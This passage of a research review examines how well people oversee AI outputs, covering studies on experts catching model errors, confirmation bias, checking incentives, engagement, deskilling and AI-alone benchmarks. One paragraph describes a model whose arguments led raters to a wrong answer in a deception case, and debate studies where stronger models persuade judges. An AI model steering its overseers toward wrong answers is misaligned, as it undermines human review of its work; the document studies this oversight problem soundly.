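AI help generally made both non-experts and clinicians more accurate. The non-experts improved largely by deferring to the AI, and they believed the language model's explanations whether or not the explanations were right. Vague explanations convinced them more than specific ones, and they were more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had helped them. Clinicians, by contrast, resisted the AI's errors. They did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, without an explanation, and the language model's explanations helped them less than any other kind.

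Orson Xu, who led the study, thinks clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion. His account fits another finding, that the people who deferred most to the AI were those who did worst without it.

The groups are harder to compare than they seem because they did different tasks. A clinician listing several diagnoses can add the AI's wrong suggestion and still keep the right one, but someone who has to call a mole cancerous or harmless will get the answer wrong by following a wrong prediction. Being able to list several diagnoses may therefore explain some of the clinicians' resistance to the AI's errors. Zewe doesn't report how many errors either group caught, so it is also unclear whether clinicians caught enough to beat the AI alone.

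Specialists may use explanations differently from primary care clinicians. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate when they saw explanations with the AI's predictions than when they saw the predictions alone. The benefit was unrelated to how much experience they reported with dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification. The gain is an average over all cases, so it could come from accepting more right predictions, catching more wrong ones, or both.

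Programming offers a cleaner comparison because beginners and advanced programmers can check the same work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six Python tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it contained a silent defect, an error that the checks did not detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

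| Self-rated Python skill | People | Silent defects fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The trend is statistically significant, though the beginner and advanced groups are very small. Knowing Python helped, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Even the advanced programmers missed more than 40% of the defects, and people rarely knew that they had missed one. In 79% of the tasks where a silent defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some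 of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the researchers Morey, Rayo and Woods, describes an experiment with a more worrying result. In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from one to ten. Depending on the condition, they worked without AI, with the AI's predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with vital signs on which the AI had marked the relevant data, or with both the prediction and the marks.

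The researchers measured how well people distinguished emergencies from other cases. Compared with having no AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. If the score is the gap between people's concern for emergency patients and their concern for the others, a fall of 100% means they were equally concerned about both groups, and a larger fall means they were more concerned about the non-emergency patients. This interpretation fits the researchers' report that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, and the reverse.

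The loss from misleading predictions was larger than the gain from good ones, but how much this matters depends on how often the AI misleads. If every prediction were as good or as bad as these extremes, the gains and losses would cancel when about 36% of predictions were misleading, using the midpoint of each range. A useful warning system should mislead less often than that, so it could raise average performance. Morey, Rayo and Woods object to judging it by the average, because a few missed emergencies can outweigh many small improvements. The participants had also found some of the cases easy without AI, so the AI led them to misjudge cases they could have judged correctly themselves.

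Students made up 97% of the participants in this experiment, though it is often described as showing that experts fail to catch AI errors. The researchers say that in their work neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes, but a dozen nurses are too few to establish that for nursing. The skin and programming studies suggest that knowledge of the subject does help. In data reanalysed by Campagner and colleagues, clinicians corrected 42% of an AI's errors in one study and 66% in another. Experts therefore catch some mistakes but miss enough that a very accurate model can still do better alone.

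### Whether better models make people check less

As a model improves, its users have more reason to trust it and fewer errors to practise catching. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested the effect on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications for mathematical ability. Some had no AI, and the rest had an AI that was right either about 75% or about 85% of the time. In a well-known summary, the management professor Ethan Mollick writes in his book *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with the better AI became lazy and made worse decisions than those with the weaker AI or none.

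The accuracy figures are less dramatic. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated them from a table in Dell'Acqua's working paper.

| AI given to recruiters | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

Recruiters did about equally well in all three groups. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application, and they did worse than those with the weaker AI on a measure based on their confidence, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Collins doubts that the difference in decision quality would appear in a repeat of the experiment. The two groups also read different descriptions of their AI. The better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some", so the wording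 may have influenced recruiters as much as the stated accuracy.

If recruiters had blindly followed the better AI, they would have scored 85%. They scored 74.4%, so they must have reversed at least one in eight of its correct recommendations, and more if they corrected any of its errors. Collins remarks that, if anything, they deferred too little. Recruiters can put in less effort and still overrule the AI often, which gives worse results than either paying attention or always following it. This supports removing people from simple prediction tasks more than it supports giving them a weaker AI.

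Gérard Cachon, a professor of operations at the Wharton School, argues that even people who understand the AI perfectly might put less effort into checking its work. According to Wharton Human AI Research's summary of his argument, workers expect that a careful review will probably find nothing, so their employer has to pay them more and more to do one. Cachon says the price "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

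When an employer pays a bonus for each correct final answer, the bonus needed to get workers to check the model's answers rises as the model becomes more accurate. Consider a worker who values the effort of checking an answer at $1, and an employer who can't see that effort. If the model is wrong one time in ten and a check finds every error, checking raises the chance of the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $10 for the worker to bother. If the model is wrong one time in a hundred, the bonus has to be at least $100. The employer pays this on nearly every answer, because nearly every answer is right whether or not anyone checks it. Paying only for errors found would be much cheaper, but someone would have to verify that the reported errors are real.

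Cachon's argument assumes that workers check the model's output only for the money. Doctors and lawyers also check to protect their reputations, meet professional duties and avoid lawsuits, and these reasons don't weaken as the model improves. But the argument doesn't depend on anyone overrating the AI, so better information about the AI's accuracy wouldn't remove the problem.

Another possibility is that people check but mostly find reasons to agree. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to each judge 48 difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated how likely each was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always.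 It was right on 75% of the questions.

People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing the research, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers attribute this to *confirmation bias*, people's tendency to seek out and favour information that supports their existing beliefs. A long answer contains many claims, and most of them are true even if the conclusion is false. Someone who looks up a few of the true ones may then trust the whole answer.

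A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the larger group, and two scored lower than almost everyone in it. Seeing the model's answer seems to have pulled everyone's scores towards the model's own, which helps weak researchers and holds back strong ones. The evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison group was small and not randomly assigned.

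Recchia and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Khan and colleagues varied the model's strength. The model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, and a judge decided whether to believe it. Judges agreed with stronger models more often and became less accurate as a result. Real assistants don't choose at random which side to argue, so a better one will be wrong less often. But its errors may be harder to detect, in which case people would catch a smaller share of them even if they tried just as hard.

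### Whether money makes people check

The evidence that incentives remedy low effort is weak. The best result comes from Marcoccia's film experiments, where the online participants were five to seven percentage points more accurate when money was at stake. Payment made no significant difference to the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment.

Recchia and colleagues changed how they paid the freelancers partway through the study. The first 67 people earned a fixed $17.50 per question. The other 39 also got $15 for each right answer to 45 of the questions, a bonus that nearly doubled the fee. Among those given only GPT-4's answer, average accuracy was 74% both with and without the bonus. People in the bonus group still grew more confident in wrong answers as they did their research. The researchers also changed the instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus, but a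 large effect should have been visible.

The studies differ in what a careful person could do. Many of the film participants could have said that they didn't know, or relied on their memory of the film. The freelancers already spent 20 minutes researching each question, in fields they didn't know. More effort helps only people who know where to direct it. This may also be why raters in the study by Shi and colleagues did not consistently give better answers in conditions where they took much longer.

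Cachon suggests making checking easier instead of paying more for it, for example with AI tools that audit other AI's output. Shi and colleagues cite one such tool, OpenAI's CriticGPT, which points out bugs in code written by a language model. Individual reviewers performed better with it but did not surpass the model alone.

A recent failure may also make people more alert to mistakes, though perhaps not for long. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come between the failure and the defect. Dissanayake and colleagues found the difference statistically significant after adjusting for task difficulty, though the lower figure came from just six people. Participants also fixed more silent defects in the second half of the session (51.4%, compared with 27.8% in the first),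 after seeing the results of their earlier solutions. Practice might explain some of this improvement, but it is consistent with Berger and colleagues' finding that synergy was higher in experiments that gave people feedback.

### Judging first

If people anchor on the AI's answer, they might catch more errors by writing down their own answer first. In the skin study, according to Zewe, people deferred more to the AI when the explanation came before they made a diagnosis. The researchers suggest showing users other conditions to consider only after they commit to a diagnosis. Shi and colleagues also propose testing this, citing earlier work on interfaces that force people to think before they take advice.

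People can still miss a model's mistakes when they answer before seeing its answer. The freelancers in the confirmation-bias study estimated the answer to every question before seeing GPT-4's, and they still became more confident in its wrong answers. In a companion experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 online participants guess the answers to four questions and then discuss them with GPT-3.5. Their first guesses were right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, and guesses that unreliable give people little reason to resist the model. The quiz players who beat their AIs also answered first, but they often knew something that the AIs didn't.

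Orson Xu's explanation implies that judging a case before seeing the AI's answer should help experts more than novices. The trial by Everett and colleagues doesn't support this, since physicians who answered first did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps, but the AI in that trial often repeated the physician's ideas. A better test would hide the physician's answer from the AI and report accuracy separately for the cases the AI gets wrong.

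### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Another approach is to give people the evidence without the AI's conclusion. The strongest support for this is Jain's fact-checking experiment, where it helped raters when the AI was right and did not hurt them when the AI was wrong, at least until they had practised.

The nursing experiment included a similar condition, in which the AI marked the relevant vital signs but made no prediction. AI Frontiers reports that the marks helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong, though both effects were weaker than with predictions. Adding the marks to a prediction made no significant difference, so showing the evidence did not protect people from wrong predictions.

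Suggesting questions to research also didn't help people who had already seen the model's verdict. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, half the freelancers received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they might research to test its answer. They averaged 73%, compared with 74% for those without the list. Better questions might have helped, since specialists judged that only about 40% of the suggested ones would have led a non-expert in a useful direction.

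Showing people arguments for both answers is more promising. In the companion experiment, half the participants read GPT-3.5's case for each of the two answers before they talked to it. Participants who didn't read the arguments scored 69%, significantly below the 75% that GPT-3.5 scored when asked directly. Those who did scored 73%, which is not significantly different from GPT-3.5's score. Nearly all the improvement came on questions the model had got wrong. But the researchers had not planned that comparison, and the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

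Sonnet's candidate answers also came with arguments, yet raters who saw them caught fewer errors. Both results can hold, because Recchia and colleagues compared two groups who both had an AI, while Shi and colleagues compared people with and without AI help. People may do better hearing both sides than hearing one, but still catch fewer errors than they would alone. The model's instructions may also matter. GPT-3.5 had to argue for each answer as if it were true, whereas Sonnet wrote a short rationale for each candidate, including those it rated unlikely. In one deception case, two of the three raters chose the wrong answer. Sonnet had privately given that answer a 95% chance of being right, and its argument for the correct alternative began with "one could argue".

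## Whether using the assistant more gives better answers

If experts miss many of the model's right answers because they never ask for them, those who use the assistant more should do better, and an employer could raise quality just by telling staff to use it. This is hard to test, partly because "using it more" can mean several things.

### Four measures of engagement

*Engagement* is how much the expert uses the assistant. Researchers can measure it by the number of messages the expert sends, the share of the case's questions put to the model, the amount of case text supplied, or the time spent. The table shows how these measures can give different results, using three invented physicians who each answer five questions about the same written case.

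| What the physician does | Messages | Questions put to the model | Case text supplied | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pastes in the case and all the questions, then skims the reply | 1 | 5 of 5 | All | 2 minutes |
| Looks up one drug with a series of short queries | 8 | 0 of 5 | Almost none | 10 minutes |
| Summarises the case and argues with the model about the diagnosis | 5 | 1 of 5 | About half | 20 minutes |

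A physician who pastes everything into the assistant ranks as the most engaged if engagement is measured by questions and text, but the least engaged if it is measured by messages and time. This physician gives the model the information required for a good answer but leaves little time to notice an error. A physician who argues with the model for 20 minutes may find an error, or may cause the model to abandon a right answer.

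Questions and text therefore indicate whether the expert could have received good advice at all. Messages and time show more about what the expert did with the advice, but not whether the expert was checking it carefully or was confused.

### Questions that physicians never asked

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Clinical Reasoning*, Healy and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison from the first GPT-4 trial with 22 physicians in the UK. Each physician answered structured questions about four written cases and had access to a language model, through a purpose-built web application, for two of the cases. Physicians averaged 73.7% with the model and 66.3% with conventional resources (p = 0.001). Because every physician worked both ways, the gain can't be due to one group having more capable physicians.

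The assisted physicians still scored 21.3 points below the model alone, so the model scored about 95%. Access to the model closed roughly a quarter of the gap between its score and that of physicians working without it.

According to the chat logs, physicians put only 30% of the case questions directly to the model, and Healy and colleagues think this under-use contributed to the shortfall. A rough calculation supports them. If physicians had scored 95% on the questions they asked the model and their usual 66.3% on the rest, they would have averaged 74.9%, close to the 73.7% they achieved. This would mean that they used the model's advice well when they had it, but lost most of its benefit because they didn't ask it about most of the questions.

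But the calculation assumes they asked about typical questions, and they probably asked about the ones they found hard. If they would have scored only 50% on those questions without help, taking all the model's advice would have raised their average to about 80%. They would then have missed nearly half the benefit of the advice they received, so not asking would be only part of the problem.

The gain also varied a lot between physicians, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points around an average of 7.4. If the gains followed a bell curve, about a quarter of physicians would have done worse with the model than without it. That is a rough estimate from 22 people, but it weakens the case for telling all physicians to use the assistant more. Healy and colleagues recommend training, and systems that consult the model by default.

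### Whether supplying the whole case helps

In the American trials, the researchers gave GPT-4 the whole case when they tested it alone, while physicians using it decided how much to type in. The first trial's researchers suggested ineffective prompting as one explanation for their result. *Augmentation or erosion?* also lists this explanation, along with two others, that physicians may have anchored on their first diagnosis and may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it.

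In *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) examined whether it mattered how much of a case physicians gave the chatbot. They expected more case text to produce more thorough replies and higher scores. They first interviewed 22 physicians who had worked through three sample cases with GPT-4, and used the interviews to describe four approaches to giving the chatbot input.

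| Approach | What the physician gives the chatbot | Reasons physicians gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy-paster | The entire case | It takes the least effort, or it should produce a fuller reply |
| Selective copy-paster | Chosen sections of the case | The whole case might overwhelm the chatbot |
| Summarizer | A summary in the physician's own words | Irrelevant details might mislead it, or pasting feels like outsourcing one's thinking |
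| Searcher | Queries of a sentence or less | The physician has an answer in mind and needs one more fact |

Physicians on the team then read the chat logs from the diagnosis trial and the later trial on managing patients. They classified each case by the largest amount of text the participant had supplied. The logs covered 95 diagnostic cases from 22 physicians and 158 management cases from 42. Pasting in the whole case and searching were the most common approaches, and no approach had higher scores than the others on either kind of case.

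This counts against the simplest explanation of the gap, that physicians gave GPT-4 too few facts. Pasting in the whole case gave it the same facts the researchers had given it, though without their carefully refined prompt. If missing facts were the main problem, physicians who pasted in the whole case should have done better than those who typed a short query.

However, the physicians chose their own approach, and Siden and colleagues warn of a high risk of *confounding*, meaning that another difference between the groups may have affected the result. Physicians who searched often had an answer already. If physicians searched on the cases they found easy and pasted in the hard ones, equal scores would mean that pasting had helped. Dividing the diagnostic cases four ways also left few in each group, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

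Siden and colleagues did not examine GPT-4's replies, so the physicians who supplied more text may have received better replies and failed to use them, or the replies may have been about the same. One interviewed physician noticed that the chatbot picked up points from the full case that their own summary had glossed over, so the extra text affected the replies at least sometimes.

Comparing the two trials also gives some reason to doubt that more use brings more benefit. Physicians in the trials left the chatbot unused more often on management cases than on diagnostic ones. The interviewed physicians generally disliked GPT-4's replies on management cases, which they found too broad or poorly suited to the particular patient and setting, and relied more on their own experience. Yet it was in the management trial that assisted physicians scored about as well as GPT-4. This is weak evidence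 because the cases and marking differed between the trials, but it doesn't suggest that the physicians in the management trial needed to use the chatbot more.

### Novices with hours to spend

Physicians in these trials had about ten minutes a case, which may be too little time to learn how to get good answers from a chatbot. In a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). The 57 participants had little or no experience in the field.

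Participants worked either with the internet only or with the internet and a choice of language models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which was added partway through. Ten participants alternated between the two conditions, and the other 47 worked in one.

Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times as accurate, but their confidence interval for that figure (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy with the models was about three and a half times as high, which is still a large improvement.

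Even so, the models alone often beat the novices who were using them. On one of the eight tests, the models alone scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. On another, the scores were 61% and 42%, and on a third, both scored 41%. The clearest exception was a public test on which assisted novices scored 28% and the best model alone 21%. A few participants found questions from that test posted in full online, so the result is weaker evidence that the novices added something of their own.

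Participants recorded their best guess at regular intervals. On most tests, scores improved over time for people who had the models and barely moved for people who didn't. This is the best sign in any of these studies that longer use helps. Extra thinking time can't fully explain the improvement, because the people without models had it too. But even after hours of work, the novices often scored lower than a model did from a single prompt.

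This may be partly because the novices relied on the models too little. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models did better. Of those with access to the models, 83% tried to verify at least some of the output. Experts have more knowledge to check a model's output against, so they may not benefit from deferring more.

### Why heavy users may score higher or lower

None of these comparisons shows what would happen if the same person used the assistant more. People turn to an assistant when a question is hard, which can make a useful assistant look harmful. Suppose using it raises an expert's chance of a right answer by ten percentage points on every question. The expert answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and consults the assistant on 20 of the easy questions and 80 of the hard ones.

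| | Accuracy without the assistant | Accuracy with it | Questions answered without it | Questions answered with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy questions | 80% | 90% | 80 | 20 |
| Hard questions | 40% | 50% | 20 | 80 |

With the assistant, the expert gets 18 easy questions and 40 hard ones right, or 58 out of 100. Without it, the expert gets 64 easy ones and 8 hard ones right, or 72 out of 100. A researcher who compared the two totals would find that using the assistant was associated with a score 14 points lower, even though it had helped on every question.

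Skill can bias the comparison the other way. A physician who understands a case asks better questions and recognises a good reply, but would also score well without the assistant. If skilled physicians use the assistant more, heavy use will look beneficial even if it has no effect.

Message counts have a further problem, because people who are stuck keep asking. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025) reports that programmers who chatted with the coding assistant Copilot were more efficient than those working without it only when they chatted a few times. Programmers who accepted the suggestions Copilot shows as they type were more efficient even at high levels of use. The paper explains the difference by saying that chat messages take more thought to write. But long chats may also be a result of the task going badly. The paper also measured efficiency, and more efficient programmers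 don't necessarily write better code.

Statistical adjustment solves only part of this problem. Siden and colleagues adjusted for some cases being harder than others and some physicians being better than others. Their adjustment doesn't account for a physician finding a particular case hard because it falls outside their specialty, and physicians might use the chatbot differently in those cases.

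### Randomising engagement

To find out whether more use causes better answers, researchers would have to randomise how much each expert uses the assistant. The first GPT-4 trial randomised only whether physicians had access to the model. Goh and colleagues did not require physicians to use it in any consistent way, so that the trial would resemble practice.

A trial could test whether using the model more improves physicians' answers. Every physician would have the same model, screen and time limit. For each case, the trial would randomly assign the physician either to put every question to the model or to decide which ones to ask. It would separately randomize whether the model receives the whole case or the physician's own summary. This would spread hard cases evenly across the conditions and let researchers compare the same physician's answers under each. Randomizing by case is safer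 than randomizing by question, because a reply about the diagnosis may also help the physician choose the next step.

The researchers would need to save and grade both the model's replies and the physicians' answers, so that they could report results separately for cases the model got right and cases it got wrong. They would also need to test the effect of time separately, for example by making some physicians wait two minutes after the model's reply before submitting an answer.

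People who are forced to ask the model may ignore its reply. A study can instead show a reminder to ask on randomly chosen cases. Suppose the reminder raises the share of questions that physicians put to the model from 30% to 70%, and raises their average score by 6 points. The extra questions are 40% of the total, so asking the model added an average of 6 ÷ 0.4, or 15 points, on those questions. This calculation works only if the reminder affects scores solely by making physicians ask. The result applies only to the extra questions, not to the ones physicians would have asked anyway.

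The payments in Marcoccia's film experiments came close to randomising how often participants requested advice, since they led participants to request it less. But the money may also have made participants more sceptical of the advice they did request, so the payments don't isolate the effect of requesting it.

Research on learning has a similar gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that its randomised trials assigned people different interfaces or kinds of feedback, but not how much of the thinking to leave to the AI. The researchers could, at best, observe part of that.

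### Whether heavy use wears down skill

Heavy use of an AI assistant could improve experts' answers now but erode their skills, making them worse at checking its answers later. The main evidence from experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

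*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies performed without it. According to Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the study involved experienced gastroenterologists at four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. The centres began using AI routinely in late 2021.

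Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of colonoscopies done without AI. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points for this six-point drop, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true drop could be small.

The larger doubt is whether the AI caused the drop. All four centres introduced it, so the study had no comparison group of doctors working without it over the same months. Anything else that changed that winter, such as workload or the mix of patients, could have lowered the rate. Differences in patients' age and sex don't seem to explain the fall, although patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma. The raw rates give an odds ratio of 0.73, and the ratio after adjustment was 0.69, a slightly larger fall. Other differences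 between patients could still have contributed, and the researchers stress the limits of an observational study, according to Scimex's media release.

A lower detection rate also doesn't prove that the doctors had lost an ability. They may have looked less carefully because they had got used to the AI pointing things out, and they might recover quickly if it were permanently removed. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, on later work by Okumura and colleagues, takes the opposite view of the long-term effect.

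If the Polish drop, about a fifth of the original detection rate, does reflect a loss of skill, it could matter for oversight. If a model is right 90% of the time, and an expert corrects half its errors but spoils one in twenty of its right answers, the pair does half a percentage point better than the model alone. If the expert's skill at catching errors fell by a fifth, so that they corrected only 40% of them, the pair would do half a point worse than the model alone.

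### Giving up when the AI is gone

Randomised experiments provide better evidence of cause, but the ones described here did not study experts. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments. Some participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave these participants three more problems to solve alone. The other participants had no AI at any point.

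| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The gap measured in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers, so the exclusions removed more weak participants from the group without AI. The researchers fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank to six points.

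People who had used the AI also skipped more problems, which Liu and colleagues interpreted as a loss of persistence. The difference was statistically significant in the first and third experiments but not in the second. Participants lost nothing by skipping problems or answering wrongly, whereas a professional usually has something to lose.

In the second experiment, scores on the final problems varied widely with how people said they had used the AI. Those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the problems, those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and those who hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%. Liu and colleagues say that these comparisons are not necessarily causal. The people who ignored the AI also did much better than the group that never had it, who solved 77%. Neither group had any help from the AI, so the difference probably reflects the kind of person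 who turns help down. The choice between hints and answers may also reflect differences between people, although the groups had similar scores on the test beforehand.

The whole experience lasted about 15 minutes, and the final problems came immediately afterwards. The effect could fade within the day or build up over years of use.

### Which ways of using an assistant preserved understanding

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar test with programmers. The 52 participants had 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

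These participants were experienced programmers but new to the quiz material. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, calls them "mostly junior" in its account of the trial. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The quiz gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs to check an AI's work. Participants without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which may have taught them more.

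The researchers also watched recordings of the participants at work and sorted those with the assistant into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
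| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

Message counts and time spent are misleading measures of engagement here. The people who kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code sent between 5 and 15 messages, took the longest, and learned the least. Unlike the other groups, the high-scoring groups asked for explanations or thought the problem through. The two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked it follow-up questions otherwise worked almost exactly like the four who delegated everything, but they scored more than twice as high.

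Each group had only two to seven people, so any one of these averages could be due to chance. The participants also chose how to work, so people who were already struggling may have ended up asking for one fix after another. Anthropic acknowledges that the analysis doesn't show that the way of working caused the scores. The quiz measured what people understood minutes after the task, not the quality of their code or what they remembered a month later.

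*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which the researchers assigned the kind of help, which avoids the problem of students choosing it themselves. About a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor, with a version designed to give hints instead of solutions, or with no AI. The ordinary tutor raised practice scores by 48%, but its students then scored 17% lower than the no-AI group on an exam taken without AI. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127%, and its students did not do detectably worse than the no-AI group on the exam. Because the students were still learning the subject, the trial is better evidence about training new professionals than about preserving the skill of experienced ones.

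## Whether tests of the AI alone measure the expert's job

Experts' loss of skill would matter less if the AI could do their job without them. Its scores when working alone seem to show that it often could, but in most of the medical comparisons, researchers gave it a complete written case and a prompt they had prepared. People had therefore already done part of the job, and critics object that the scores measure only how well the AI did the rest.

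### The human work inside the score

A written case leaves out the work of gathering the facts. Somebody has already interviewed the patient, examined them, chosen tests and discarded most of the irrelevant details. The case also comes with questions attached, so the model doesn't have to work out what to ask. And nobody holds the model responsible for its answer, whereas a doctor may have to explain a mistake to the patient, a court or a licensing board.

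Narang (2026) interviewed Adam Rodman, a physician and senior researcher on a study in which a model outscored doctors, for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* Rodman says language models are very good at combining information a physician has collected, and at collecting information from a patient verbally. He says they are not at all good at the rest of the diagnostic work, such as examining the patient, hearing the hesitation in their voice and calling other people.

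In the GPT-4 trials, the physicians and the model received the same written cases. This was a fair test of interpreting a case, but it left out gathering the information, which may be where a doctor adds the most. Suppose a diagnosis depends on one fact that emerges only if someone asks the right question or examines the patient. With that fact, the AI is right 90% of the time and a doctor using the AI 85%, so the AI leads by five points on written cases that include it. Without the fact, both are right 40% of the time. If, in a clinic, the AI obtains the fact from 80% of patients and the doctor from 95%, the AI is right for 80% of patients and the doctor for about 83%, although both interpret cases as well as before.

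The objection matters most in jobs where the expert can question a patient or client. It matters less when a company pays an expert to write a reference answer to a written question, because the expert sees the same text as the model and the test leaves out little of the job. The same is true when an expert judges whether a sentence is accurate.

Some researchers have made the AI gather the facts itself, as in four of the eight medical studies listed in the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a commentary in Nature Medicine.

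| What the AI had to do | Measure | Physicians | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interview actors playing patients, by text chat | Right diagnosis put first | 66% | 78% |
| Do the same with skin photographs, heart traces and documents | Right diagnosis among the first three | 68% | 80% |
| Manage a patient over several visits, by text chat | Appropriate plan at the first visit | 72% | 95% |
| Search the records of past emergency patients | Right diagnosis | 78.1% | 87.8% |

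These results weaken the objection, because the AI still did better when it had to ask the questions. But the physicians in the first three studies were at a disadvantage, since they had to use an unfamiliar text chat and couldn't examine anyone. In the fourth, the researchers generated the simulated patient's answers from hospital discharge summaries. Doctors write those at the end of a stay, so the answers already reflected some of the doctors' work.

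None of the four studies reports a score for physicians using the AI. Only three of the eight do, and all three used written cases. Two are the GPT-4 trials. In the third, 20 physicians and a Google model worked on 302 published cases. The right diagnosis was among the first ten diagnoses listed for 44.4% of cases when physicians worked without the model, 51.7% when they used it, and 59.1% when the model worked alone. All the evidence in this list that assisted physicians do worse than the AI therefore comes from tests in which someone else had already gathered the facts.

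### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI published HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench, in which physicians had edited models' replies. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the scores. The physicians who wrote replies for comparison had unlimited time and web access.

| Source of the replies | Score |
| --- | --- |
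| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical professionals with features such as medical literature search, outscored the physicians by 15.3 points. The same model without the clinical features outscored them by only 4.4. The Decoder says it is unclear how much of the difference comes from those features and how much from the way OpenAI built the test. Either way, the score for "AI alone" depends heavily on what engineers have built around the model.

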